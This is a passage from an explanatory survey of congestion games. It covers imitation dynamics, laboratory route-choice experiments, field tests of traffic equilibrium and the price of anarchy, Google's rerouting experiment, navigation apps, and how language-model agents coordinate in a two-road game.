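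Ackermann, Fischer and colleagues (2008), in *Concurrent Imitation Dynamics in Congestion Games*, designed a rule that needs very little information. All users have the same list of routes. In each round, every user looks at the route of one other user chosen at random and calculates what it would cost to switch there alone. If the saving is above a small minimum, the user switches with probability

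(λ/d) · (current cost − new cost)/(current cost),

where λ is a constant and *d* is an upper limit on the elasticity of costs. Elasticity is the percentage by which a road's cost rises when its load rises by 1%, so a road that costs the fourth power of its load has an elasticity of 4.

Dividing by *d* prevents users from overshooting. Suppose 600 drivers are on one road and 400 on another, the delay on each road is the fourth power of its load, and λ is 1. Without the division, about 192 drivers would switch on average, leaving 408 on the first road and 592 on the second. With it, about 48 switch, and the loads become 552 and 448.

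Ackermann and colleagues prove that under this rule, with a suitable λ, Rosenthal's potential falls on average in every round until nobody can gain noticeably by imitating someone else. If the highest possible cost is fixed, the number of rounds until nearly all users have costs close to the average grows only with the logarithm of the number of users. Switching at the same time can be an advantage because thousands of users can adjust in one round instead of taking turns.

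Imitation, like the replicator dynamics, never returns traffic to a route that nobody uses. A route can be lost by chance if all its users leave in the same round. Ackermann and colleagues show that this is very unlikely when each user picks a single link and empty links have no delay. For other games, they suggest having users sometimes try a route at random, which leads to an equilibrium in the long run.

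Traffic researchers study the same trade-off in day-to-day models, which describe how traffic changes from one day to the next. In a common type, drivers predict the travel time on each route, choose routes with shorter predicted times more often, and revise their predictions using the actual travel times. The weight they give to the latest day corresponds to the step size.

Suppose that on the earlier 100-minute roads, a predicted disadvantage of ten minutes lowers the odds of choosing a road by a factor of e, or about 2.7. If drivers move their predictions a fraction w of the way towards the latest travel times, a small difference between the roads' predicted times changes by a factor of 1 − 6w each day. Traffic returns to an even split if w is below one third. If w is one half, the factor is −2, and a small disturbance doubles every day, as it does in the two-road model with a = 12.

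## What do people do in laboratory congestion games?

When many users switch at once, the outcome depends on how strongly they react to delays. Experimenters can observe these reactions by having a group of people choose routes repeatedly in a laboratory. The players are usually students, who sit at separate terminals and earn more when their trips are shorter.

In laboratory congestion games, average loads usually come close to equilibrium. But many players never settle on a route, and fewer than half show a clear tendency to respond to a bad trip as best-reply dynamics predicts.

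### Two roads and 200 trips

In *Commuters route choice behaviour*, Selten, Chmura and colleagues (2007) had groups of 18 students choose between a main road and a side road 200 times. With n users, the main road takes 6 + 2n and the side road takes 12 + 3n. Players earn 40 minus their travel time in each round. At equilibrium, 12 players take the main road and six take the side road, so every trip takes 30 and everyone earns 10. The equilibrium is strict, because a player who switched alone would travel for 32 or 33. It is also almost optimal, since moving one player to the side road would raise total earnings only from 180 to 181.

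The average load on the side road was almost exactly six players, with 5.98 in the six sessions where players learned only their own travel time and 6.06 in the six where they learned the times on both roads. But the load kept changing from round to round until the end of every session, with a standard deviation of 1.5 to 1.9 players. Swings of this size lengthen the average trip only from 30 to about 30.8.

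Random choice can also produce average loads close to equilibrium. This game has a mixed equilibrium in which every player takes the main road with a probability of about 68%, but it fits the data less well. It implies an average of 5.72 players on the side road and 72% more road changes than Selten and colleagues observed.

Individual players mostly did not settle on one road. On average, between four and five of the 18 players changed roads each round, and only four of the 216 players never changed. When players could see both travel times, the number of changes fell over time in all six sessions. When they saw only their own, it fell in two sessions, rose in two and showed no clear trend in the other two. Players who changed roads more often tended to earn less. Players may have failed to settle partly because the game has 18,564 pure equilibria, one for each set of six players who could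 take the side road, and they had no way to agree on one.

In other networks too, people do not always form fixed habits, even after long experience. *Aligning LLM agents with human learning and adjustment behavior* (2025) describes an experiment in which 15 people chose routes for 160 rounds. Nine chose between an expressway and one local road, and six between the same expressway and another local road. At least six of the 15 substantially changed their pattern of choices during the experiment.

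### Leaving after a bad trip, or staying

A player who has just had a slow trip might switch roads, expecting the same road to be crowded again. Selten and colleagues call this the direct response. But if many others are about to switch for the same reason, it is better to stay. The contrary response is to stay after a bad trip and switch after a good one.

In this game, the direct response is the best reply to the previous round's traffic, because switching alone would have raised the payoff of a player who earned less than 10 and lowered the payoff of a player who earned more than 10.

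The contrary response can be a best reply to what the player expects others to do next. Suppose nine players are on each road, so trips take 39 on the side road and 24 on the main road. A side-road player who is the only one to switch cuts their trip to 26. But if three of the other eight switch too, the player does better to stay, because a trip then takes 30 on the side road and would take 32 on the main road.

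Selten and colleagues classified 44% of players as direct and 14% as contrary, and left 42% unclassified. In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (2026), human players also favoured the direct response. Selten and colleagues' test for a direct player is fairly loose, since the odds of changing roads need only be more than three times as high after a bad trip as after a good one. Someone who changes after 30% of bad trips and 10% of good ones would pass, even though a player who always made best replies to the previous round would change after every bad trip and never after a good one.

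Some players therefore tend to choose the best reply to the previous round, but not everyone does. If everyone did, a single extra player on the side road would set the whole group swinging between the two roads, like the five drivers in the earlier example. Real groups avoided such swings because most players stayed where they were in any given round. The direct and contrary responses also partly cancel out, because after a crowded round on the side road, direct players leave it and contrary players arrive from the main road.

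These differences between players may come from experience rather than character. Selten and colleagues simulated identical players who could take the main road, take the side road, respond directly or respond contrarily. The more a player had earned from an option, the more often they chose it. The simulated players developed different habits because their early luck differed. Six summary statistics, including average load and the number of road changes, fell within the range of the real sessions. But only one of the 12,100 combinations of starting values the researchers tried produced this result, which weakens the evidence.

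### Braess's network with 18 players

In Braess's network, adding a free link makes everyone worse off at equilibrium. Rapoport, Kugler and colleagues (2009), in *Choice of routes in congested traffic networks*, tested whether this would happen with real people. In their first experiment, each of the two routes had a narrow road that cost 10 times its load and a wide road that always cost 210. Without the link, the equilibrium has nine players on each route, at a cost of 300 each. With the link, all 18 players take it, and each pays 360. Players received 420 per round and kept what was left after travel costs, so the link cut equilibrium earnings from 120 to 60.

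In *Effects of Prior Investment and Personal Responsibility in a Simple Network Game*, Aoki, Ohtsubo and colleagues (2007) report that three groups played 40 rounds without the link and then 40 with it, while three other groups played in the opposite order. The order made no difference, and every player in all six groups was using the link by round 40.

The players took a while to switch to the added link. *The Effect of State Representation on LLM Agent Behavior* (Goodyear, Guo and Johari, 2025) reproduces the average loads from the experiment. Without the link, the two routes averaged 9.02 and 8.98 players. With it, an average of 14.8 players took the link over the 40 rounds, while about 3.2 used the old routes.

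This delay is evidence against best replies. As in the earlier example with four drivers, the link is the best choice whatever the others do, so a player making best replies would have used it from the first round. This also makes the experiment an easy test of equilibrium, because players can reach equilibrium without predicting what anyone else will do.

Aoki and colleagues repeated the experiment with 144 Japanese students in eight groups, who played 40 rounds without the link, 40 with it and then 40 without it. Players received 400 per round, so equilibrium earnings were 100 without the link and 40 with it. In the two control groups, average earnings fell from 95.5 to 46.5 when the link opened. All 144 players earned less with the link than they had before, but a few still avoided it until the end. If everyone else takes the link, a player who avoids one narrow road pays 30 more but saves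 each of the other 17 players 10.

Few of these players seem to have foreseen the problem. Before trying the link, 83 of the 144 said they would prefer the network that included it. After 40 rounds with it, only ten still did. Aoki and colleagues had charged some groups for the link and led some players to believe that their own choices had helped bring it about. In the groups that received both treatments, six of 36 players still wanted to keep the link, compared with one of 36 in the control groups.

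The even split without the link is only limited evidence for equilibrium, because the average loads would also be nine and nine if all 18 players tossed a coin in every round. Players tossing coins would earn 95 per round on average, close to the 93.4 to 95.5 that the actual groups earned in the first 40 rounds. The 12–6 split in the experiment by Selten and colleagues is better evidence, because tossing a fair coin would not produce it.

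Morgan, Orzen and Sefton (2009), in *Network architecture and traffic flows*, studied Braess's paradox and the older Pigou–Knight–Downs paradox. In the second, drivers use both a congested road and a slower road whose travel time is fixed. If a planner widens the congested road, more drivers join it until the two roads again take equally long, so nobody saves any time. In the experiments, changes in traffic undermined the early gains from such improvements and, in Braess's network, lowered players' earnings, as theory predicts.

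Average traffic was again close to equilibrium, but Morgan and colleagues found systematic deviations. A simple model of reinforcement learning, in which players are more likely to repeat choices that have paid well, reproduces the general pattern of these deviations. Players can therefore approach equilibrium without working out a best reply.

### A larger network and partial convergence

In *Degrading network capacity may improve performance*, Gisches and Rapoport (2012) used a network with more routes, where the best choice depends on what others do. Their 180 students played in ten groups of 18. The basic network has four routes, with equilibrium loads of 3, 3, 6 and 6 and a cost of 190 per player. Adding two free links creates two new routes. At the new equilibrium, six players take one new route and 12 take the other, nobody uses the original four, and the cost rises to 240 per player.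 Each group played 60 rounds with the links, then 60 without them.

Five groups learned the loads and costs on all routes after each round. The other five learned only about the route they had taken. With the links open, the average loads were:

| | Equilibrium | All routes shown, rounds 1–60 | All routes shown, rounds 51–60 | Own route shown, rounds 1–60 | Own route shown, rounds 51–60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
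| First new route | 6 | 4.6 | 5.3 | 4.0 | 5.0 |
| Second new route | 12 | 9.4 | 10.5 | 9.1 | 9.9 |
| Original four routes together | 0 | 4.0 | 2.2 | 4.9 | 3.1 |

Traffic moved towards equilibrium, but between 12% and 17% of choices in the last ten rounds were still on the original routes, which should have been empty. A minority of players made most of these choices. Of the 90 players who saw all routes, 43 never took an original route in the last ten rounds, 17 did so once or twice, and 30 did so more often. In one typical session, one player never changed route in either network, while four others changed in almost every round of both.

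These players had little reason to be careful. At equilibrium, a player who switched from a new route back to an original one incurred an extra cost of only 10 points. Gisches and Rapoport paid players for 12 of the 120 rounds, at one dollar per 60 points, so the switch cost less than two cents on average. They also suggest that some players may have used the original routes deliberately, hoping that others would follow and everyone would earn more.

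Without the links, average loads matched the equilibrium within the first few rounds. Players earned 91.0 per round if they saw all routes and 93.5 if they saw only their own, compared with 100 at a pure equilibrium. They would have earned 86.7 if they had all randomised independently with the probabilities of the symmetric mixed equilibrium. They therefore coordinated better than they would have by randomising independently, although many kept switching. Gisches and Rapoport conclude that their data support equilibrium for the group but not for individuals.

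### Does information help?

In the experiment by Selten and colleagues, showing players the travel times on both roads slightly reduced the swings in traffic, although telling all drivers that a road is empty could lead too many of them to take it. The standard deviation of the number of players on the side road averaged 1.67, compared with 1.78 when players saw only their own travel time. Players who saw both times also changed roads a little less, perhaps because they didn't need to try the other road to find out how busy it was.

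Gisches and Rapoport found that players who saw all routes earned less than players who saw only their own. With the added links, the better-informed players moved faster towards the inefficient equilibrium, and the less-informed players earned 11% more. But the less-informed players also earned about 3% more without the links, when moving towards equilibrium would have raised earnings, so slower learning cannot be the whole explanation.

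The effect of information can also change over time. In *Congestion Information and Efficiency*, Noussair and Qiao (2026) had players in 48 groups of six choose between two roads. One road costs each user its load and the other costs each user twice its load. Total cost is lowest when four players take the first road and two take the second, which is also an equilibrium and costs each player 4. Each group played 40 rounds in which no players were informed about past congestion on both roads, 40 in which half were, and 40 in which all were, in varying order.

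Informing everyone made the outcome worse at first and better later. In the groups' first set of 40 rounds, fully informed groups were at the 4–2 split about 26% of the time early on, compared with 31% for uninformed groups. In the last ten rounds, fully informed groups were at it about 55% of the time, compared with 33% for uninformed groups. Information also helped groups settle, though only partly. Late in play, fully informed groups that reached this split were at it again in the next round about 69% of the time, compared with 33% for uninformed groups.

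The uninformed groups did no better than chance on this measure. Six people who each take the first road with a probability of two thirds will split four and two about 33% of the time. Over all 40 rounds, however, information reduced the average cost very little. In that first set, it was 4.59 with nobody informed, 4.56 with half informed and 4.55 with everyone informed.

Noussair and Qiao also compared models of how players learn. The best one assumes that players recall a few random past rounds and take the road that did better in them. It fits best when players recall at most two or three rounds, and it predicted average costs and loads more accurately than a standard model in which players gradually update their view of each road. The road chosen this way can differ from the best reply to the previous round's traffic or to the long-run average. Because players recall different rounds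 each time, they can keep switching roads even after long experience.

*An experimental study of the Online Information Paradox* tested a network in which, in theory, giving drivers information during the trip increases total travel costs. The paradox appeared in 11 of the 12 groups, each of which had 12 people.

A recent reanalysis suggests that such information also changes how people choose. *Statistical Inference of Day-to-Day Traffic Dynamics* (2026) fitted a day-to-day learning model to data from a route-choice experiment. The model accounted for most of the variation when players had to commit to a route without information, but it did not fit well when they received information, probably because they were then also reacting to events during the trip.

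### Are these games like commuting?

Even the largest of these groups is tiny compared with a city's traffic. Random swings should shrink relative to the total as the number of people grows. In the two-road experiment by Selten and colleagues, the standard deviation of the number of players on each road was about 9% of all players. If 18,000 drivers varied their choices just as much but independently, it would be about 0.3%. The swings would not shrink this way if thousands of drivers reacted to the same news, so small groups may overstate some kinds of instability and miss others.

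Small groups are a fairly demanding test of Braess's paradox, because cooperation should be easier among 18 people than among thousands. In some of these games, players could have doubled their earnings by all avoiding the link. Gisches and Rapoport argue that reciprocity and punishment, which matter a great deal in two-person games, had no effect in groups of this size. If so, strangers in a city are even less likely to cooperate to avoid the paradox.

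Low stakes are a more serious concern for claims about individuals. Someone who risks less than two cents might change routes out of boredom, while a commuter who risks 20 minutes might not, so the experiments may exaggerate how much people switch. Differences between networks may also be more obvious to players than they would be on real roads, because subtracting travel costs from a fixed reward magnifies them. In the larger network used by Gisches and Rapoport, removing the links cuts the equilibrium travel cost by 21% but doubles earnings.

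Fixed networks also make learning easier. In the laboratory, the same people face the same cost functions in every round, with no accidents, bad weather or visitors. Selten and colleagues fitted 200 rounds into about an hour and a half, but a commuter would need most of a year to make as many morning trips, and the roads might change in the meantime. Gisches and Rapoport defend fixed conditions because they let experimenters match the theory's assumptions precisely, which isn't possible in field studies. This is a good reason to trust the experiments as tests of the theory, but it doesn't show that people behave the same way on real roads.

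Gisches and Rapoport designed their study partly to answer two other objections, that earlier networks were too simple and that players knew too much about other routes. Average traffic still moved towards equilibrium when players had six routes and information about only one of them, but more slowly than when they had full information. In a changing network, drivers might not have time to get that close to equilibrium.

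## Does traffic on real roads match the equilibrium?

Many traffic forecasts assume that drivers are in equilibrium. Researchers can check this against records of real trips by asking whether drivers keep the same routes from day to day, whether another route would have been faster, and how far total travel time is from the minimum. A good result on one of these questions doesn't imply a good result on the others. Drivers may keep to a slow route out of habit, and at the equilibrium of Pigou's two-road example, no driver can arrive sooner by switching roads alone, but total travel time is a third above the minimum.

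### Students travelling to school in Singapore

In 2016, almost 50,000 Singapore students carried a small sensor for up to four days as part of a national science project. The sensor scanned nearby Wi-Fi hotspots every 13 seconds, which showed roughly where the student was. *How bad is selfish routing in practice?* (Monnot, Benita and Piliouras, 2017) uses the morning trips from home to school. Removing unreliable records left 32,588 trips by 15,875 students.

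The researchers used an algorithm, rather than asking the students, to infer whether each trip was by car, bus or metro. The algorithm used clues such as speed and the distance to the nearest stop, and was about 85% accurate. The researchers counted two trips as following the same route if the area between their tracks on a map was smaller than the area of a narrow band drawn around the tracks.

Of the 9,352 students with at least two recorded mornings, 62% always used the same main means of transport. About 94% of those also kept to the same route, so roughly three in five of all the students repeated the whole trip. These choices look steadier than those of laboratory players, but bus and metro lines are fixed, and a few days in one week can't show whether traffic is slowly shifting.

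Monnot and colleagues tested whether students could have travelled faster by comparing neighbours who lived in the same 400-metre square, went to the same school by the same kind of transport, and left within the same 20 minutes. A student's regret was how much longer their trip took than the fastest trip in the group. Among students who weren't the fastest in their group, the median regret was 4 minutes 40 seconds and the mean was about 6 minutes, on trips that averaged about 29 minutes.

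Monnot and colleagues call this behaviour nearly optimal, though six minutes is a fifth of an average trip. Their measure understates regret when no neighbour used the fastest route, and overstates it when a student chose the best route but missed a bus. A check in a later version of the study, *Routing Games in the Wild* (2017), suggests that luck mattered a good deal. Of the 230 groups that appeared with the same members on at least two days, 113 had the same student finish fastest every time. That is about the half that chance would produce for two students on two days, and most groups were about that small.

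### Do drivers take the fastest route?

For *Do People Use the Shortest Path?* (2015), Zhu and Levinson put GPS devices in the cars of Minneapolis–St. Paul residents for up to 13 weeks. They used the speeds of these cars to work out the fastest route for each trip. Only 34% of all trips, and 13.5% of commutes, followed that route exactly, but about half of all trips took less than 30 seconds longer than the fastest route, and almost 90% took less than five minutes longer.

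Time lost relative to the fastest route is a better test of equilibrium than the route taken, because several routes can be equally fast. In the laboratory game with a main road and a side road, for example, a third of the players take the side road at equilibrium. If a program listed the main road as the fastest route, those players would count as being on the wrong road, although none of them could gain by switching.

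Measured by time lost, drivers in Minneapolis–St. Paul were fairly close to an approximate equilibrium with a five-minute threshold. That threshold is generous, because the average commute there takes only 24 minutes. About 30% of commutes took at least 20% longer than the fastest route.

Yildirimoglu and Kahraman (2018), in *Searching for empirical evidence on traffic equilibrium*, tracked taxis carrying passengers in the Chinese city of Shenzhen on one weekday. For each trip, they worked out the fastest route at the measured travel times and the route a planner would choose after counting the delay to others. About 28% of trips matched that fastest route exactly, and 18% matched the planner's. But 28% of trips also matched the route that would be fastest on empty roads, so these figures alone don't show that drivers were avoiding congestion.

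The selfish routes predicted the total traffic in each part of the network to some extent, and did so better than they predicted individual drivers' routes. In the laboratory, too, equilibrium described the group better than the individuals.

### Why equilibrium is hard to test

A driver who takes a slow route may not know about a faster one, or may know about it and prefer a road with fewer traffic lights. Location records look the same in both cases. Zhu and Levinson cite evidence that drivers care about tolls, reliability and scenery as well as time, and suggest that some drivers in their study may have been dropping off a child or stopping briefly for coffee.

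If researchers explain every slow trip by a personal preference, any stable pattern of traffic counts as an equilibrium and the theory can't be proved wrong. But researchers who assume that travellers care only about speed will count some reasonable choices as mistakes. In Singapore, for example, students who used public transport took about eight and a half minutes longer on average than the fastest car user in their neighbourhood group. Calling this a poor choice of route would be odd, since a permit to own a car there often costs more than the car.

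Demand also changes while researchers are measuring. An equilibrium is defined for a given amount of traffic, so a driver who changes routes may be reacting to new conditions rather than still looking for the best route under the old ones. For one part of their study, Zhu and Levinson used only three weeks of commutes from before a replacement bridge opened, because traffic was stable then.

Researchers also know little about the roads that people didn't take. They measure travel times from the vehicles they track, so they may have no data for a back street that none of those vehicles used. Drivers also know little about roads they haven't taken, and they misjudge travel times even on roads they know. Some models therefore assume that drivers choose the route they believe is fastest, with random errors in their estimates. This is more realistic, but it makes equilibrium harder to refute without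 separate evidence about what drivers believe.

### How far is the total from the best possible?

To calculate a city's price of anarchy, we would need to know how many people travel between each pair of places and how each road's travel time depends on its load, and then find the best possible division of traffic. Monnot and colleagues instead divided the students' total recorded travel time by the total that Google's route planner gave for the same trips. The ratio was 1.22 with Google's car times for early on a Sunday, when traffic is light, and 1.11 with its car times for a busy Tuesday morning.

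If the recorded trips are close to equilibrium and typical of the city's traffic, the price of anarchy is at most about 1.22. No plan can get people to school faster than the quickest route on an empty road, so the total time in light traffic is at most the lowest possible total in normal traffic. Dividing by the light-traffic total instead of that lowest total therefore cannot lower the ratio.

This limit can be much too high. Suppose everyone must use the same jammed road, and trips take three times as long as they would on an empty road. The ratio is then 3, but no planner could reroute anyone, so the price of anarchy is 1.

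Monnot and colleagues treat 1.11 as a lower limit on the price of anarchy, but this is harder to justify. The figure is the ratio of the students' travel times to those on the fastest routes in ordinary weekday traffic. At an exact equilibrium, everyone would already be on a fastest route, so the ratio would be 1 whatever the price of anarchy. The extra 11% may come from students taking slow routes, or from differences in how Google and the sensors measure a trip.

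Both figures also combine cars with public transport. Google's bus and train times didn't depend on traffic, and the ratio for these trips was about 1. Bus and train trips made up roughly three quarters of the total time in the light-traffic comparison, so they made the combined ratio much lower. For cars alone, the ratio was 1.94 with light-traffic times and 1.40 with heavy-traffic times.

In the later version of their study, Monnot and colleagues keep only the comparison with uncongested travel and call the ratio the "stress of catastrophe". They use more optimistic car times and leave waiting at stops out of the ideal trip, which gives a ratio of 1.34 overall, 1.86 for cars and 1.18 for public transport. They contrast 1.34 with 2.15, the worst case for fourth-power costs, and estimate that Singapore would lose another 730,000 hours a day if its ratio were that high.

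This comparison suggests that the worst case is a poor forecast for the average traveller. It is much weaker evidence about drivers, because an upper limit of 1.86 is compatible with any price of anarchy from 1 to 1.86. Monnot and colleagues also cite a study of part of eastern Massachusetts that used data on road speeds to estimate demand and travel-time curves. It estimated the price of anarchy itself at about 1.5 on average.

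### Light, heavy and medium traffic

The price of anarchy depends on the amount of traffic, as in Braess's network. Pigou's example shows why. It has two roads, one that always takes an hour and one that takes x/1000 hours when x drivers use it.

| Drivers | Total hours at equilibrium | Lowest possible total | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 250 | 250 | 1 |
| 750 | 562.5 | 500 | 1.13 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 750 | 1.33 |
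| 2,000 | 2,000 | 1,750 | 1.14 |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 9,750 | 1.03 |

With 500 drivers, the narrow road is so quick that even a planner would put everyone on it. With 10,000, at least nine in ten drivers take the wide road whether they choose for themselves or a planner assigns them, so the planner can't reduce the average travel time much. The ratio is highest at 1,000 drivers, above which some drivers use the wide road at equilibrium.

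Cominetti, Dose and Scarsini (2019) prove in *The Price of Anarchy in Routing Games* that this is typical of networks with affine costs and a single origin and destination. The ratio always peaks at a level of demand where the set of fastest routes changes. A large network can have many such levels, so the ratio may rise and fall several times as traffic grows.

Colini-Baldeschi and colleagues proved that the ratio approaches 1 in both very light and very heavy traffic when travel times are polynomial functions of traffic. In the simplest light-traffic case, each journey has a single fastest route on empty roads. Everyone takes that route, and a planner would choose it too.

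Suppose the time on each road is a + bx^d, with the same power *d* everywhere. One more driver adds a + (d + 1)bx^d to the total travel time, including their own. In heavy traffic *a* hardly matters, so each driver adds about d + 1 times their own travel time on any road. If two routes are equally fast, an extra driver therefore adds about the same amount to the total on either one, which is the condition for an optimum.

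Colini-Baldeschi and colleagues calculated the ratio for a standard model of the roads of Sioux Falls, South Dakota. It is exactly 1 up to about 37,000 trips an hour. It then rises, but is back down to about 1.005 at the median traffic of 360,000 trips an hour. According to Cominetti and colleagues, research on Boston, London and New York found a similar pattern, with oscillations at medium levels of traffic. The equilibrium and the optimum in the Sioux Falls study are both computed, so its figures don't show whether real traffic matches either one.

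A ratio close to 1 can also mean that every route is so jammed that rerouting would not help commuters. Car trips in Singapore take 1.86 times as long as they would on empty roads, which is hard to reconcile with Colini-Baldeschi and colleagues' suggestion that the city's low ratio reflects light traffic.

### Google's rerouting experiment

Changing some drivers' routes is a more direct way to find out whether traffic could flow better. Arora and Kreidieh (2026), in *The power of collaboration*, describe an experiment that Google ran in ten major US cities over six months and published in *Nature Cities*. In each city, the researchers chose about 100 regularly congested road segments. They alternated treatment days with control days, when Google Maps worked as usual. On treatment days, it added an artificial penalty to the chosen segments, which steered drivers towards alternatives with similar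 travel times. This changed the recommended route for under 2% of observed trips.

Switching the treatment on and off for a whole city at a time made sense because drivers share the roads. If Google had rerouted randomly chosen drivers, the rest would also have had emptier roads, and comparing the two groups would have missed much of the benefit.

The median increase in speed was around 2% on the chosen segments. It was around 0.35% over all affected segments, including those that took the diverted traffic, or around 0.5% in the morning and afternoon peaks. In Atlanta, for example, traffic moved from the central highway to more roads, mostly around the edge of the city.

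These results are good evidence that the usual pattern of traffic wasn't optimal, since a small change to it raised speeds overall. Higher speeds may not mean equally shorter trips, though, because diverted drivers may have gone further. The results also don't show that traffic was out of equilibrium, because moving a few drivers between equally slow routes can help everyone else while barely slowing those who move, as Pigou noticed with his carts.

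We also can't infer from the experiment how much a full optimum would save. If a planner moves 20 of Pigou's 1,000 drivers from the narrow road to the wide one, their trips still take an hour and everyone else's become 2% shorter. The optimum moves 500 drivers and cuts total travel time by 25%. In another network, the first few moves might achieve most of the possible saving.

A full optimum would probably also inconvenience drivers more than Google's diversions did, since Google sent people only to routes with similar travel times. Physics Today's *Centralized routing scheme could relieve traffic congestion* (2016) reports on a study of rush-hour traffic in five cities, including Boston and Rio de Janeiro, in which lowering total travel time meant adding a few minutes to some people's trips.

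Drivers had little chance to react to the treatment, because it kept switching on and off. If Google made it permanent, commuters who don't use the app might notice that the highway was faster and switch to it. In laboratory versions of Pigou's roads, such reactions undermined the early gains from widening the congested road. An experiment with weeks of treatment instead of days could show whether this also happens in a city.

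### When most drivers follow an app

Google's experiment changed what an app recommended to a small share of drivers. The evidence on what happens as more drivers follow ordinary recommendations comes from simulations. *Quantifying the sustainability impact of Google Maps* (Arora, Li and colleagues, 2021), which reports one of Google's own simulations, found that users in Salt Lake City saved 6.5% of their travel time on average, and that those the app had sent on a different route from their original one saved 12.5%. These figures cover the app's users in traffic during the Covid-19 pandemic, and they may not hold when everyone follows the same advice.

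Cornacchia, Pedreschi and colleagues (2024), in *The Traffic Concentration Effects of Urban Navigation Services*, simulated morning traffic in Florence, Milan and Rome. Some drivers followed recommendations from Google Maps, TomTom and other services, and the rest took the fastest route, with random errors. The researchers raised the share of drivers following an app from zero to 100% in steps of ten percentage points.

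When few drivers followed an app, traffic used slightly more of the road network than it did without the apps. Once adoption passed a threshold of 25% to 50%, depending on the city and the service, traffic began to concentrate on fewer roads. When everyone followed an app, the number of road segments in use was 12–14% lower in Florence, 4–7% lower in Milan and 10–14% lower in Rome.

Concentration sometimes helped. In heavy traffic in Milan, full adoption of Google Maps or any of the TomTom services cut carbon dioxide emissions by 19–22%, apparently because the apps sent drivers to major roads that had spare capacity. In Rome, where the major roads were already busy, emissions fell at first as adoption rose, but at full adoption they were 2% higher with Google Maps and 9% higher with Bing Maps than with no app.

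Two features of the simulation probably exaggerate the concentration. Drivers without an app make random errors that spread them over more roads, so replacing them with drivers who follow consistent advice almost automatically reduces the number of roads in use. The apps also based their recommendations on typical traffic at that time of day, not on the traffic in the simulation, so they kept sending drivers to a road however crowded it became.

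Real navigation services use live traffic data. Cabannes (2022) concludes in *The impact of information-aware routing on road traffic* that navigation apps have spread congestion through the road network, the opposite of what Cornacchia and colleagues found at high adoption. The two findings may be compatible, since an app with live data can direct drivers away from a main road as it fills up. But if the app sends thousands of drivers to the same alternative at once, the congestion may just move there.

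## What do software agents do in congestion games?

Navigation apps recommend routes that drivers can choose to ignore, but in some studies programs make every choice themselves. Some of these programs are language models, which read a description of the game each day and choose a route. Others follow a simple rule for learning from past travel times. Some groups of agents reach equilibrium, some cycle, and others stay in a costly state even though almost every agent could gain by leaving it.

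### Fifty agents and two roads

In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari had 50 copies of the language model GPT-5.4 mini choose between two identical roads for 60 days. A road with n of the N agents takes 20 + 80n/N minutes. At equilibrium the agents split evenly and every trip takes 60 minutes. This split is also optimal, so the price of anarchy is 1.

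On the first day, the agents were assigned roads at random. After that, each agent received the rules, its own roads and travel times for the last five days, and an instruction to consider how other drivers might react. The researchers compared four versions of a daily traffic report, with ten runs of each.

| Daily report to all agents | Average trip | Agents changing roads each day |
|---|---|---|
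| None | 96 minutes | 99% |
| Yesterday's travel times on both roads | 71 minutes | 66% |
| A tip naming yesterday's less crowded road | 64 minutes | about 70% |
| The tip, plus a warning that many drivers may follow it | 95 minutes | 7% |

All four averages are worse than the 60.8 minutes that agents would get by tossing coins.

Without a report, the agents behaved like the five drivers who all reply to yesterday's traffic. In one run, 29 of the 50 agents were on the slower road on the second day. The next day all 29 switched and 19 of the other 21 stayed, which put 48 on the same road. From then on, almost the whole group changed roads every day.

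With the warning, about 96% of the agents stayed on one road. When agents avoid the empty road because others may go there, it stays empty, so the next day's report repeats the same tip and warning. None of the ten runs had left this pattern by day 100.

This state persists and makes trips slow, but it is not an equilibrium. With 47 agents on one road and three on the other, a trip on the crowded road takes 95.2 minutes, while an agent that switched alone would need only 26.4. Best-reply dynamics would reach an even split from this state in 22 moves. The agents are not no-regret learners either, because always taking the other road would have cut their travel time by more than two thirds.

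The agents reacted to the current message more than to their own experience. When travel times replaced the tip and warning on day 31, at least 96% of agents immediately chose the emptier road, which moved the jam there. The average trip then fell to between 67 and 74 minutes within a few days. Adding travel times while keeping the warning reduced the average only from 95 to 86 minutes, although agents could now see that the other road was much faster.

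Warning only some of the agents led to shorter average trips than warning all or none. About 70% of agents that saw travel times chose the less crowded road, compared with 4% of those that saw the warning. At these rates, if 30% of agents get the warning and the rest get travel times, about half of the group would take each road. In groups of 20, the average trip took 65 minutes with five agents warned, compared with 71 with none warned and 95 with all warned.

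Standard learning models would not have predicted these results. The researchers also simulated agents that estimate each road's travel time from experience and usually take the faster one. Reporting travel times raised these agents' daily switching rate from 50% to 88%, but lowered the rate for the language-model agents. The simulated agents also could not respond to the warning, because their rule cannot process text.

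### Do other models do the same?

Ezaki and colleagues repeated the comparison with Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. The warning made these agents avoid the recommended road more often too, but it added only about 3 and 5 minutes to the average trip, and neither model's groups became stuck on one road.

Reasoning, a setting in which a model works through a problem before answering, helped GPT-5.4 mini. With the warning, trips averaged 70 to 75 minutes when reasoning was on and 91.5 when it was off. But reasoning hurt the newer GPT-6 Luna. No groups became stuck with reasoning off, but all ten did at the default reasoning setting, where trips took about 92 minutes under the bare tip and 90 with the warning. A newer model or more reasoning therefore doesn't reliably prevent the problem.

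The instructions may have contributed to it, because they told every agent to think about how others would react. In one run with the warning, the agents mentioned other drivers switching or crowding a road in 89% of their stated reasons. But a model's stated reason may not show how it made its choice.

### People and agents on the same roads

Twelve groups of 20 people played this game for 40 rounds, earning more for shorter trips, and did not get stuck. Their trips averaged 62.0 minutes when they saw travel times and 61.8 when they saw the tip and warning, compared with 73 and 96 minutes for groups of 20 GPT-5.4 mini agents.

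Twenty people tossing coins would also average 62.0 minutes, so these groups coordinated no better than chance. Unlike coin-tossers, though, some people took the less crowded road on most days and others avoided it on most days, and they largely kept these habits throughout the session. The habits cancelled out, and on average 51% of people chose the less crowded road. With the warning, 98 of 100 agents chose the less crowded road less than 10% of the time, compared with 11 of 120 people.

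With the warning, almost all the GPT-5.4 mini agents gave what Selten and colleagues call the contrary response, which was rare among their human players. The agents changed roads after essentially all fast trips but only 3% of slow ones.

The researchers then put people and GPT-5.4 mini agents in the same groups of 20, all with the tip and warning. They ran eight groups with each mix.

| Agents in the group | Average trip, people | Average trip, agents | Average trip, everyone | People's choices that followed the tip |
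|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 61.3 | 61.2 | 61.3 | 65% |
| 10 | 57.2 | 66.5 | 61.9 | 83% |
| 15 | 43.5 | 80.2 | 71.0 | 91% |

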